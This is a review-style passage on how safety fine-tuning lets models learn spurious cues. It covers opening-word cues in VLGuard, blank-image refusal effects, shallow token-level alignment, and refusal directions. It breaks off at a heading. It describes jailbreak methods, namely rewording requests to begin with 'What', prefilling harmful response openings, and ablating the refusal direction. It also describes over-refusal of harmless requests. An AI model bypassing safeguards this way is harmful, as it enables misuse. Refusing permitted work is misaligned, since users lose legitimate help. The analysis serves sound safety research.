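# Safety behaviour learned from spurious cues: how it can be steered and where it fails to generalise

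## How safety training works and what a shortcut cue is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After this training, it will continue almost any text, including instructions for building a weapon. Developers therefore use further training, called safety fine-tuning, to teach chat models to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. They also apply it to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The model's safety depends on which feature of a request it learns to respond to, and the training procedure does surprisingly little to determine that feature.

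### The training objective

The data come in two parts. One holds harmful requests, each with the response the developers want, usually a short stock refusal that opens with an apology. The other holds harmless requests with ordinary answers, sometimes along with general material whose only job is to keep the model's other abilities intact. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, a study of vision-language models, write the combined objective as a sum to minimise:

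L(θ) = ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

θ is the model's adjustable weights, D_u is the unsafe data, and D_r is the retained harmless data. Each ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output. The factor γ, which is zero or larger, sets how much weight damage to ordinary behaviour gets. At γ = 0, a model that refused everything could score perfectly. As γ rises, the penalty for refusing harmless requests grows.

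The loss depends only on which response follows which request, and its formula has no term for harm. It therefore doesn't penalise a model that gives the right response for an irrelevant reason.

Three families of methods can supply the loss on the unsafe data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a given response word by word. Preference optimisation takes two responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In all three, the feedback concerns the response and not the model's reasons for giving it, so the model can learn an accidental link between the wording of requests and the wanted response.

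### Core features, cues and how to measure their effect

The core feature of a request is the part that makes it harmful or harmless, such as what the user wants done. A shortcut cue predicts the safety label in the training data without making a request harmful or harmless. An opening word can be one, and so can a prompt template. The statistical link between cue and label is a spurious correlation. (Chen and colleagues write "spurious feature" for the cue itself. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms, though "spurious" more often points to an accident in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to a feature that models latch onto easily.)

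Steerability is how far someone can change a model's safety behaviour by adding or removing a cue without changing the request's meaning. Two rates measure it. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Both rates depend on how the experimenter counts. Chen and colleagues first set refusals aside, then have a second model judge whether each remaining answer is relevant to the harmful request. Off-topic answers count as safe. By default, they also give the model three rewordings of each attacked request and count a success if any of them produces an unsafe answer. This is a fair way to represent a persistent attacker, but it raises the measured success rate. An attack that worked 10% of the time, independently on each try, would score about 27% over three tries.

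### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, though the opening words in real safety datasets are similarly lopsided. The example has 1,000 training queries, half of them harmful.

| | Begins with "What" | Begins otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (should get an answer) | 450 | 50 |
| Harmful (should get a refusal) | 50 | 450 |

The rule "answer only if the first word is What" gives the right response to 450 of 500 harmless queries and 450 of 500 harmful ones, so it is right 90% of the time even though it ignores whether a query is harmful. On new queries with the same mix of openings, a model following this rule would have an attack success rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 10%. A developer could easily mistake these for the ordinary errors of a model that had mostly learned to tell harmful queries from harmless ones.

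If someone rewrites every harmful query to begin with "What" without changing its meaning, for example by turning "Tell me how to..." into "What are the steps to...", the rule produces no refusals for these queries and the attack success rate is 100%. The false refusal rate is also 100% for harmless queries that begin with any other word.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose the developer puts the model into a product where people type commands ("Summarise this", "Translate that") instead of questions. Those requests are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in wording, format, topic or task, and the model would refuse nearly all of them.

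### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers knew this pattern from image recognition before anyone looked for it in safety training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected the known cases and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another, built to detect pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. In a toy demonstration, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they no longer appeared in their usual corners.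 New test images with the usual layout could not have exposed this, because the shortcut works on them too.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually, but not always, matched the bird. They scored each model on its worst group, such as water birds on land, instead of on the average. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained standard classifiers from scratch on the same images and got 88.8% accuracy overall but 32.2% on the worst group.

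A learned shortcut produces errors in both directions. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision-language model whose fine-tuning images mostly show butterflies next to flowers. The model will tend to miss butterflies without flowers and to mistake other animals among flowers for butterflies. In safety training, the corresponding errors are successful attacks and false refusals. Finding both linked to the same cue is better evidence of a shortcut than finding either alone.

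### Why training may settle on the cue

In the invented example, the harmfulness of the query predicts the label perfectly, while the first word predicts it only 90% of the time. Experiments on small networks show that training often doesn't find the better predictor.

Part of the reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the task of telling swans from bears. A rule based only on colour gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but almost never wrong. To test the idea, they built artificial data and measured each feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. One feature needed a single straight cut and was 95% predictive, while the others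 needed several pieces each and were 100% predictive. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance, so the networks had relied only on that feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%, so they were able to learn the better rule but didn't while the easier one was available.

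Hermann and colleagues distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily the network can extract it from the input, which they call availability. Calling a feature "simple" conflates the two. In their experiments, networks could rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one, and deeper networks relied more on the available feature. The first word of a query is among the most available features.

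Gradient starvation describes how this happens during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) formalised it. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction that most reduces the loss. An example contributes less to the gradient as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Once an easy feature handles most examples, their contribution shrinks, and little signal remains for learning other features. In the formal version, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j.

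The invented example shows the size of the effect. Take the simplest model that could learn either rule, with one weight for the first word and one for harmfulness. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label, which is 0.5 for every example at the start. All 1,000 examples pull towards relying on harmfulness, for a total of 500. The total pull towards the cue is only 400, because the 100 exceptions pull the other way. Based on prediction alone, the model should therefore rely more on harmfulness. But suppose the first word is so much easier to extract that the model learns it first and comes to give 90% probability to the label it indicates. The 900 conforming examples now pull with 0.1 each and the 100 exceptions with 0.9 each, so the total pull towards harmfulness falls from 500 to 180. With a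 cue that was right 99% of the time, it would fall to about 20.

So the signal weakens but does not vanish while exceptions remain. A large network, however, can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that bigger networks did worse on the rare groups even when training gave those groups extra weight. On a task of telling blond from dark hair, worst-group error rose from about 26% in the smallest network to over 60% in the largest. Their explanation is that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising. In the invented example, a model that relies on the cue has 100 queries to memorise. If its own reading of harm were noisy enough to get more than 100 wrong, relying on the cue would require less memorising.

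Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test. They compare the situation to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, where a reader who learns to follow the arrows has no reason to learn chess. They argue that the network does badly because it fails to learn shape, not because it learns colour. When they added a penalty on overconfident outputs, the network learned both and scored 68.4% in the test.

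### Does this carry over to chat models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that began with random weights. A chat model has already learned a great deal about crime, weapons and fraud before its safety training starts, and that could change which rule is easier to learn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as choosing the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that specify the rule and the bits that correct its errors on N training examples. Correcting the cue's errors in the invented example takes about 0.47 bits per query, or 470 bits over 1,000 queries. The learner should choose the harm rule if specifying it takes fewer than 470 bits more than specifying the cue, and with 10,000 queries that limit rises to 4,700. In their experiments with coloured digits, the dataset size at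 which networks switched features closely tracked the predicted size (a correlation of 0.976). For safety data, this implies that more examples help only if they include exceptions to the cue, since a cue that never fails needs no corrections. Pretraining can also reduce the number of bits needed to specify the harm rule, which Marty and colleagues suggest is one reason pretraining helps. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites related experiments on flawed feedback, in which a strong model recovered the truth from a weaker model's faulty labels more reliably after unsupervised training on the task.

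A network can learn the true rule despite a strong shortcut cue, even without pretraining. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The parity of the largest number served as a shortcut. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, two-layer models with two attention heads found the true rule in 77% of runs, and one-layer models in 0 to 3%. When the shortcut was right half the time, and so useless, the two-layer models never found the rule. Chou and Hoang propose a variant of gradient starvation in which, once the shortcut has dealt with the easy examples, the exceptions dominate the gradient and push the network to reorganise. The runs lasted 15,000 passes over the data, far more than anyone would give a finished chat model, so the result is better evidence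 of what is possible than of what safety fine-tuning does.

Simplicity bias and gradient starvation therefore make shortcut learning plausible in safety training, but they don't establish that it happens. There are three competing explanations of why safety-trained models fail, and more than one could be true of the same model. The first is that safety training teaches the cues themselves, so models refuse based on a request's wording rather than its harmfulness. The second is that models do recognise harm, but training links this recognition to refusal so weakly that a change of wording or format can break the link. The third is that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than ability, so a model's skills extend to languages, formats and tasks that its refusals don't cover.

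## The view that safety training learns cues: evidence from vision-language models

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed support for the first explanation in their study of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. After fine-tuning on a popular safety dataset, LLaVA-1.5 refused almost every harmful request in that dataset's own test. They call this safety a mirage, arguing that the model had learned which opening words of a request go with refusals, so changing the opening word can turn refusals off or on.

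### Opening words in VLGuard

The dataset, VLGuard, pairs images with written instructions. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples. In the unsafe examples, either the instruction alone is harmful or both the instruction and the image are. The target response to these is a stock refusal.

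Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the training queries. "What" opens more than 80% of the harmless queries, while "share" occurs only in unsafe ones. People can ask for the same thing with either word, so both are shortcut cues. A word count can only establish that the training data contain a cue, so the researchers tested whether the model used it by changing the opening words of test queries and measuring how often the model refused.

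### Steering refusals in both directions

They reworded the harmful test queries to begin with "What" and the harmless ones to begin with "Share". The table compares the untuned model with models fine-tuned on VLGuard in two ways. "Mixed" fine-tuning adds the VLGuard examples to the model's general instruction training, and "post-hoc" fine-tuning trains on them afterwards. The one-try figures exist only for the 7B model (7 billion weights).

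| Model | Attack success, original wording | "What", one try | "What", three tries | False refusals, original wording | "Share", one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untuned | 64.25% | 74.43% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 7B, mixed | 0.23% | 24.66% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| 7B, post-hoc | 0.23% | 25.34% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |
| 13B, untuned | 68.10% | – | 91.86% | 0.54% | 0.72% |
| 13B, mixed | 0.45% | – | 57.01% | 4.84% | 92.63% |
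| 13B, post-hoc | 1.58% | – | 69.23% | 2.69% | 76.08% |

After mixed fine-tuning, the 7B model's attack success rate rose from 0.23% to 54.98% over three tries, and it approached 90% with more. A single change to "Share" raised false refusals from 4.48% to 91.76%. Attack success also rose on test sets from other sources, from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the image as written text.

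The false refusals are the easier half of the result to interpret, because they come from one rewording instead of three and don't require a second model to judge whether an answer is relevant. "Share" had no effect on the untuned model, or on a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on general data filtered to remove unsafe material, without VLGuard's refusals. The sensitivity to "Share" must therefore come from the safety fine-tuning.

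### Is the opening word the cause?

Rewording a query changes more than its first word, so the most useful control is a set of paraphrases that don't begin with "What". These were ineffective against the tuned model, which means that paraphrasing alone is not enough to get past its refusals.

Chen and colleagues also blanked out one word at a time and measured how the probability of a refusal changed. Blanking out "What" made a refusal of a harmful query much more likely, and blanking out "Share" made a refusal of a harmless query less likely. A tendency to refuse sentences that read oddly because a word is missing would not explain both results, since blanking out "Share" should then have made a refusal more likely too. The maps in the paper's appendix cover only two queries, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

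A third test distorted the images with noise, blur or shifted colours. Attack success after the change to "What" stayed between 54.08% and 54.75%, and false refusals after the change to "Share" stayed between 90.86% and 91.22%. The cue evidently works through the text. The model may still use the picture, since mild distortions leave its content recognisable.

Strings optimised without reference to VLGuard raised attack success to only 5.54%, but the researchers had optimised them on the untuned model, which probably made them weaker against the tuned one.

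### Repeated tries and off-topic answers

Three tries with "What" raised attack success even on the untuned model, which was not trained on VLGuard, from 64.25% to 90.27%. Repetition alone could explain that rise. If each try succeeded independently 64.25% of the time, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time. The same calculation for the tuned model, starting from 0.23%, gives only 0.7%, so repetition alone can't explain that model's rise.

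Repeated tries multiply the effect of the cue. Three independent tries at the tuned model's one-try rate of 24.66% would give about 57%, close to the measured 54.98%. The one-try rate is therefore the fairer measure of the word's own effect.

The one-try results also come with a breakdown into refusals, off-topic answers and unsafe answers. In the untuned model, attack success rose by about 10 points. Off-topic answers fell by 8 points and refusals by only 2, so most of the rise came from the model staying on topic more often. In the tuned model, refusals fell from 99.77% to 70.14%. "What" had a different effect after safety training, and it was the effect that the cue explanation predicts. (The paper's text gives 29% for one try where its table gives 24.66%. The fall in refusals was 29.6 points, so the higher figure may count every non-refusal as a success, including the off-topic answers.)

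However, the fine-tuned model still refused seven in ten harmful queries, and its attack success rate was a third of the untuned model's 74.43%. If it had learned only to answer queries that begin with "What", it would have refused none of them. Fine-tuning must also have taught it to recognise harm or to follow other cues, so "mirage" seems too strong a word.

The judge model rated relevance, not harm. If a rewording turned a harmful request into a milder question, a relevant but harmless answer would count as a successful attack. This could inflate the attack figures, but not the false refusal figures.

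Finally, the experiments cover only the 7B and 13B versions of one model family, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Their proposed remedy, unlearning, weakened both effects. It does not train the model on refusals, so the model has none to link to an opening word.

### Why "what" has the opposite effect in SPA-VL

If a word's effect comes from the training data, the same word should have a different effect after training on other data. SPA-VL can test this with a dataset of about 93,000 examples, each with an image, a safety-related question, a preferred response and a worse one. Questions that begin with "what" dominate the dataset, and the preferred response to harmful questions is a refusal.

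Chen and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning on SPA-VL. The word "what" made this model refuse more often. False refusals of harmless queries rose from about 39% to nearly 79% after one change, and levelled off at around 90% after further changes.

The difference arises because "what" marks the harmless part of VLGuard, where the right response is an ordinary answer, but opens questions of every kind in SPA-VL, including harmful ones for which training rewards refusals. Chen and colleagues suggest that training associates refusal mostly with frequent opening words like this, and only weakly with rare ones. "Please" is rare in SPA-VL, and adding it to harmful queries raised attack success from about 12% to nearly 30% on one try, and to over 60% with more tries.

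The reversal is good evidence that "what" doesn't have a fixed effect left over from pretraining. The explanation for the reversal is less secure, because Chen and colleagues' main text also links "what" in SPA-VL to unsafe answers without refusals, which fits poorly with their own result. "Please" isn't a shortcut cue in the strict sense, since it hardly occurs in the data and so can't predict much there. Its effect looks more like the third explanation, that safe behaviour fails to extend to unfamiliar wording.

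SPA-VL's harmless test questions raise another difficulty. The VLGuard-tuned 7B model refused 68.68% of them in their original wording, while the untuned model refused 14.72%. If these questions open like the ones in SPA-VL's training data, most of them begin with "what", which should have led the tuned model to answer. In that case, something else must have caused the refusals, possibly the questions' sensitive topics.

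### Stock apologies as a rival diagnosis

Ding and colleagues also found that VLGuard training makes models refuse too often, but they attribute this to the responses in the training data, not the questions. In newer models, including Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, they noticed that most of the failures began with "I'm sorry". To test their explanation, they kept VLGuard's unsafe inputs and replaced each stock refusal with a short explanation of the danger, followed by a safe response. This left any cue in the questions, including the opening words, unchanged.

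Ding and colleagues measured the result on MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with two images, one that makes the situation safe and one that makes it dangerous. The model should help in the safe situation and warn in the dangerous one. A model that ignored the image would respond the same way both times, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. The sums in the last column are calculated from their figures.

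| Model and training | Accuracy, safe situations | Accuracy, unsafe situations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 99.23% | 4.98% | 104 |
| VLGuard, stock refusals | 64.37% | 62.07% | 126 |
| VLGuard, explanations | 91.19% | 22.99% | 114 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, untuned | 99.67% | 3.00% | 103 |
| VLGuard, stock refusals | 63.33% | 60.33% | 124 |
| VLGuard, explanations | 88.33% | 35.44% | 124 |

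The sums for the models trained on stock refusals, 124 and 126, are well above those of the untuned models, so the tuned models did respond differently to the two kinds of image. This supports a milder conclusion than that of Ding and colleagues, who say these models refuse most images regardless of danger. The explanations made both models more likely to answer but no better at telling the situations apart, and the sum for Qwen2-VL fell.

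A second comparison supports the diagnosis better. Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on a new dataset of two-image examples, with responses that reason about the images, then repeated the training with the same responses rewritten to begin with "I'm sorry". Accuracy in safe situations fell from 87.67% to 43.67%, while accuracy in unsafe ones rose from 40.00% to 72.67%, so the sum of the two fell from 128 to 116. The inputs were identical, so the responses alone can change how indiscriminately a model refuses. Training on VLGuard's stock refusals also made MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which writes out its reasoning before answering, refuse too much, though less severely on this benchmark.

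The two diagnoses are compatible. A model can produce a stock apology from a cue alone, because the same few words fit every unsafe example, but it has to identify the objects in a picture to write an explanation that names them. A shortcut in the questions may therefore be sufficient only because the refusals are stock phrases. Neither group tested the combination, since Ding and colleagues didn't vary the opening words and Chen and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the refusals.

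### An attached image as a cue

Ding and colleagues also found that an image can itself be a cue for refusal, even when it is blank. They gave the VLGuard-tuned models the questions from MSSBench's safe situations in three forms. Qwen2-VL refused 17.62% of them as text alone, 32.57% with the matching picture, and 42.15% with a plain white image. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 37.95%, 42.50% and 48.65%. Both models refused most often with the white image, which contains nothing dangerous. The image accounts for only a small part of InternVL2.5's refusals, since the model refused more than a third of these harmless questions without one.

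Several commercial models behave in a similar way. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. False refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The image hardly affected how the first two models responded to plainly neutral prompts. It also made attacks using harmful prompts less successful. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the success rate fell from 18% to 0%. Both the rise in false refusals and the fall in successful attacks are what we would expect if the model treats the image as a sign of danger.

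A developer might want some of this caution, because people may attach images more often when they ask about risky things. Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not measure this, but they argue that a sensible policy based on it would treat all uninformative images alike, and the models did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused 16 points more often with a large blank image than with a small one. Adding an equal amount of irrelevant text to the request did not have this effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, so input length does not explain it. Telling the three affected commercial models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals.

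This evidence covers more models than the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The commercial models' training data are secret, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't claim that safety training created the cue. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three of the open models showed no significant increase in false refusals. In one of those three, Pixtral-12B, the blank image raised attack success from 48% to 81%. The effect of an attached image therefore varies between models, much as the role of the word "what" varies between datasets.

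Models also refuse less when the harmful content is in the image instead of the text. *MMAligner* (2026) compared text-only requests with image-and-text versions meant to have the same meaning, and found that refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.61% across four open models. Two separate judge models rated the intent as the same in almost every pair, so a loss of meaning is unlikely to explain the fall. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the layers most involved in refusals, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention over the text. In cases where the model failed to refuse, harmful image content received 2.98% of the attention over the image. The comparison is rough, because an image usually has many more parts to spread attention over than a short question has, and attention to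 something doesn't prove that it influenced the response. Still, it suggests that these models' refusals depend more on the text than on the image.

### Test questions that give away the image's harm

Standard tests did not reveal this early on because many of their questions state in words what the image shows, so a model could pass without using the image. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a safety classifier to rate image-question pairs from four benchmarks, then the questions alone. The classifier rated 54.80% of SafeBench's pairs as unsafe, and 54.40% were still rated unsafe from the question alone. The gap was under one percentage point on all four benchmarks.

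Fine-tuning on text alone did about as well as fine-tuning on images and text. The text-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe responses to 96.40% of SafeBench and 99.64% of VLSafe, while the version tuned on VLGuard's images and text scored 99.20% and 95.95%. Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 image-question pairs in which a neutral question is harmful only in combination with the image. There, the text-tuned model's score dropped to 13.99% and the image-and-text model's to 21.26%.

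These results don't directly support the theory about opening words. A harmful phrase in a question is a core feature, and a model is right to refuse because of it. Hu and colleagues show only that a high score on the older benchmarks is not evidence that a model can recognise harm in an image.

Some of their data also count against the view that text-based safety training teaches only surface patterns. Text-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe responses, mostly warnings, to 67.42% of VLSBench. Much of what it had learned from text therefore carried over to images. But Ding and colleagues tested a text-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B from the same group and found it only 3.83% accurate in MSSBench's unsafe situations. The gap may arise because VLSBench includes many images of openly alarming things, such as drugs and weapons, while in MSSBench the danger comes from an innocent question in the wrong setting.

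### Benchmarks that an image alone can solve

Neutral questions remove one shortcut, but the images may contain another. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks and found clues in the images of all five. They report most results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance level.

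In MSSBench, each of the 578 images has the same label whichever question accompanies it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from internal states that contained information about the image but not the question. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on new images. This casts doubt on the sums in the MSSBench table above, because a model could score well over 100 by learning what dangerous scenes look like, without relating the scene to the request.

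VLGuard has an even cruder clue, because simple colour statistics separate its safe and unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.989. However, 557 of its 999 images come with more than one request, and even perfectly memorising each image's label would reach only 0.721. Both numbers can be right only if the first is for image labels and the second is for labels of whole requests. A model trained on VLGuard therefore can't get all the requests right from the images alone and must also use the text, where the opening word is one of the easiest cues to learn. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, shifting the colours barely changed LLaVA-1.5's refusals, so the model doesn't seem to have relied much on the colour clue.

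Zhang, Qiu and colleagues then built a test that can't be solved from the image or the text alone. Each group of four cases combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one for help with an action. Only the action in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses just the image or just the text can pick out the unsafe case in at most half of the groups. Probes on the middle layers picked it out in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B, a much smaller model. The models therefore contain the information needed for a sound safety decision.

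The models may not combine the information from the image and the text, though. When the researchers ran the two through each model separately and joined the results, probes still reached 93.0% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. On the normal combined input, accuracy fell to 83.1% and 55.6% in the last layer tested before the model starts to answer. Some of the information had therefore become harder to read out by the point where it would have to affect the response. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues measured only these internal states, so their results don't show whether the encoded information would have affected the answers.

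## The view that models recognise harm but connect it weakly to refusal

A model can contain the information it needs for a safe decision and still give an unsafe answer. The second explanation of safety failures attributes this to a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. Support comes from measurements of how far into a response safety training affects the output, and from the internal states that precede a refusal.

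### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training has its effect. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and went through each answer token by token. At each position k, they compared the predictions of a chat model with those of its base model, the same network before any chat or safety training:

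D_k = KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before token k. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models make identical predictions and increases as their predictions differ more. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

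A shallow change can be enough to pass a safety test. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started its responses with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had learned without safety training that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% when researchers started their responses with the beginning of a harmful answer.

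Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the reward. People don't write examples that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that the opening determines the rest of a response so strongly that later tokens contribute little gradient. This resembles gradient starvation, with the opening tokens as the easily learned feature.

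Newer models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, but its refusal rate rose to over 95% when they inserted part of the chat template (the fixed markers that wrap each message and show who is speaking) midway through the harmful response. In the open models, a probe on the internal state at these markers separated harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy.

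These models therefore had usable information about harm when they would otherwise have continued answering. But by then the text included part of a harmful answer, which may be easier to recognise than a harmful request. Immediately after the request, the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations still overlapped.

Shallow alignment can be avoided. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting training examples in a staged order raised average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large difference from the base model throughout the response.

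If alignment is shallow, a cue in the request only has to change the first few tokens of the response, which would explain how one word can have so large an effect. It would not explain what normally determines those tokens. A shallowly aligned model could be responding to harm, to the request's opening word, or to both.

### Response openings in a base model

A cue can also be in the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They fixed the first tokens of the base model's responses and let the model write the rest. The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

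An apologetic opening made the model refuse safe and unsafe requests alike. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but 42.4% of responses to the unsafe requests were harmful with the first, compared with 0.2% with the second. With the second, the model's refusals also became more selective, closer to those of Olmo's chat versions. In the published examples, the model went straight into instructions after the first opening but reasoned about the request before responding after the second.

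The same weights produced both behaviours, and the opening determined which one appeared. This fits the idea of a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. It is also a case of cue learning, because the openings differ in a way that has no bearing on harm.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues traced such effects to training data, but only for mathematics. They replaced a common opening word with "chicken" throughout a training mix of 10 billion tokens and retrained the model. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, against 2.4% without the edit. An arbitrary word can therefore acquire this effect from the data. They didn't run the same experiment for refusals. Olmo's training mix already contained refusal text, so a base model isn't necessarily free of safety data. The effect also varies between models, and they found no opening that improved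 Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics.

### An internal direction for refusal

At each layer of the network, every token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these states over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

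r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each template token after the request, and kept the r that best controlled refusal on separate validation requests. To remove the direction from a state x, they subtracted its component along r, giving x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

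Later work found that a single direction was too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them raised correct and false refusals together in much the same way. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found families of directions that can control refusal.

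If refusals depend on a direction in the model's internal state, cues should work by moving the state along that direction. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this in eight models by adding harm-sounding wording to requests, which raised the refusal rate. Pushing the state back along the model's own refusal direction removed 41% to 92% of the increase. Pushing it forward on the original requests, without the added wording, raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, while pushes of the same size in random directions changed it by at most 2 points.

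A question's format can suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open and multiple-choice form. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when it usually refused the same questions in open form. It answered these usually refused questions correctly about as often as the others. For them, the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form but under 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

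Switching off the ten components most responsible for choosing an answer letter raised the probability of a refusal's first token from under 1% to about 5%. Choosing a letter therefore competes with refusing, but this explains only a small part of the lost refusals, and the evidence from the second model, Qwen3-8B, was only suggestive. The experiment shows that a format can keep the refusal signal from forming. It doesn't show that a harm signal was present all along, because using hazardous knowledge isn't the same as recognising a question as harmful.

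### A separate direction for harmfulness

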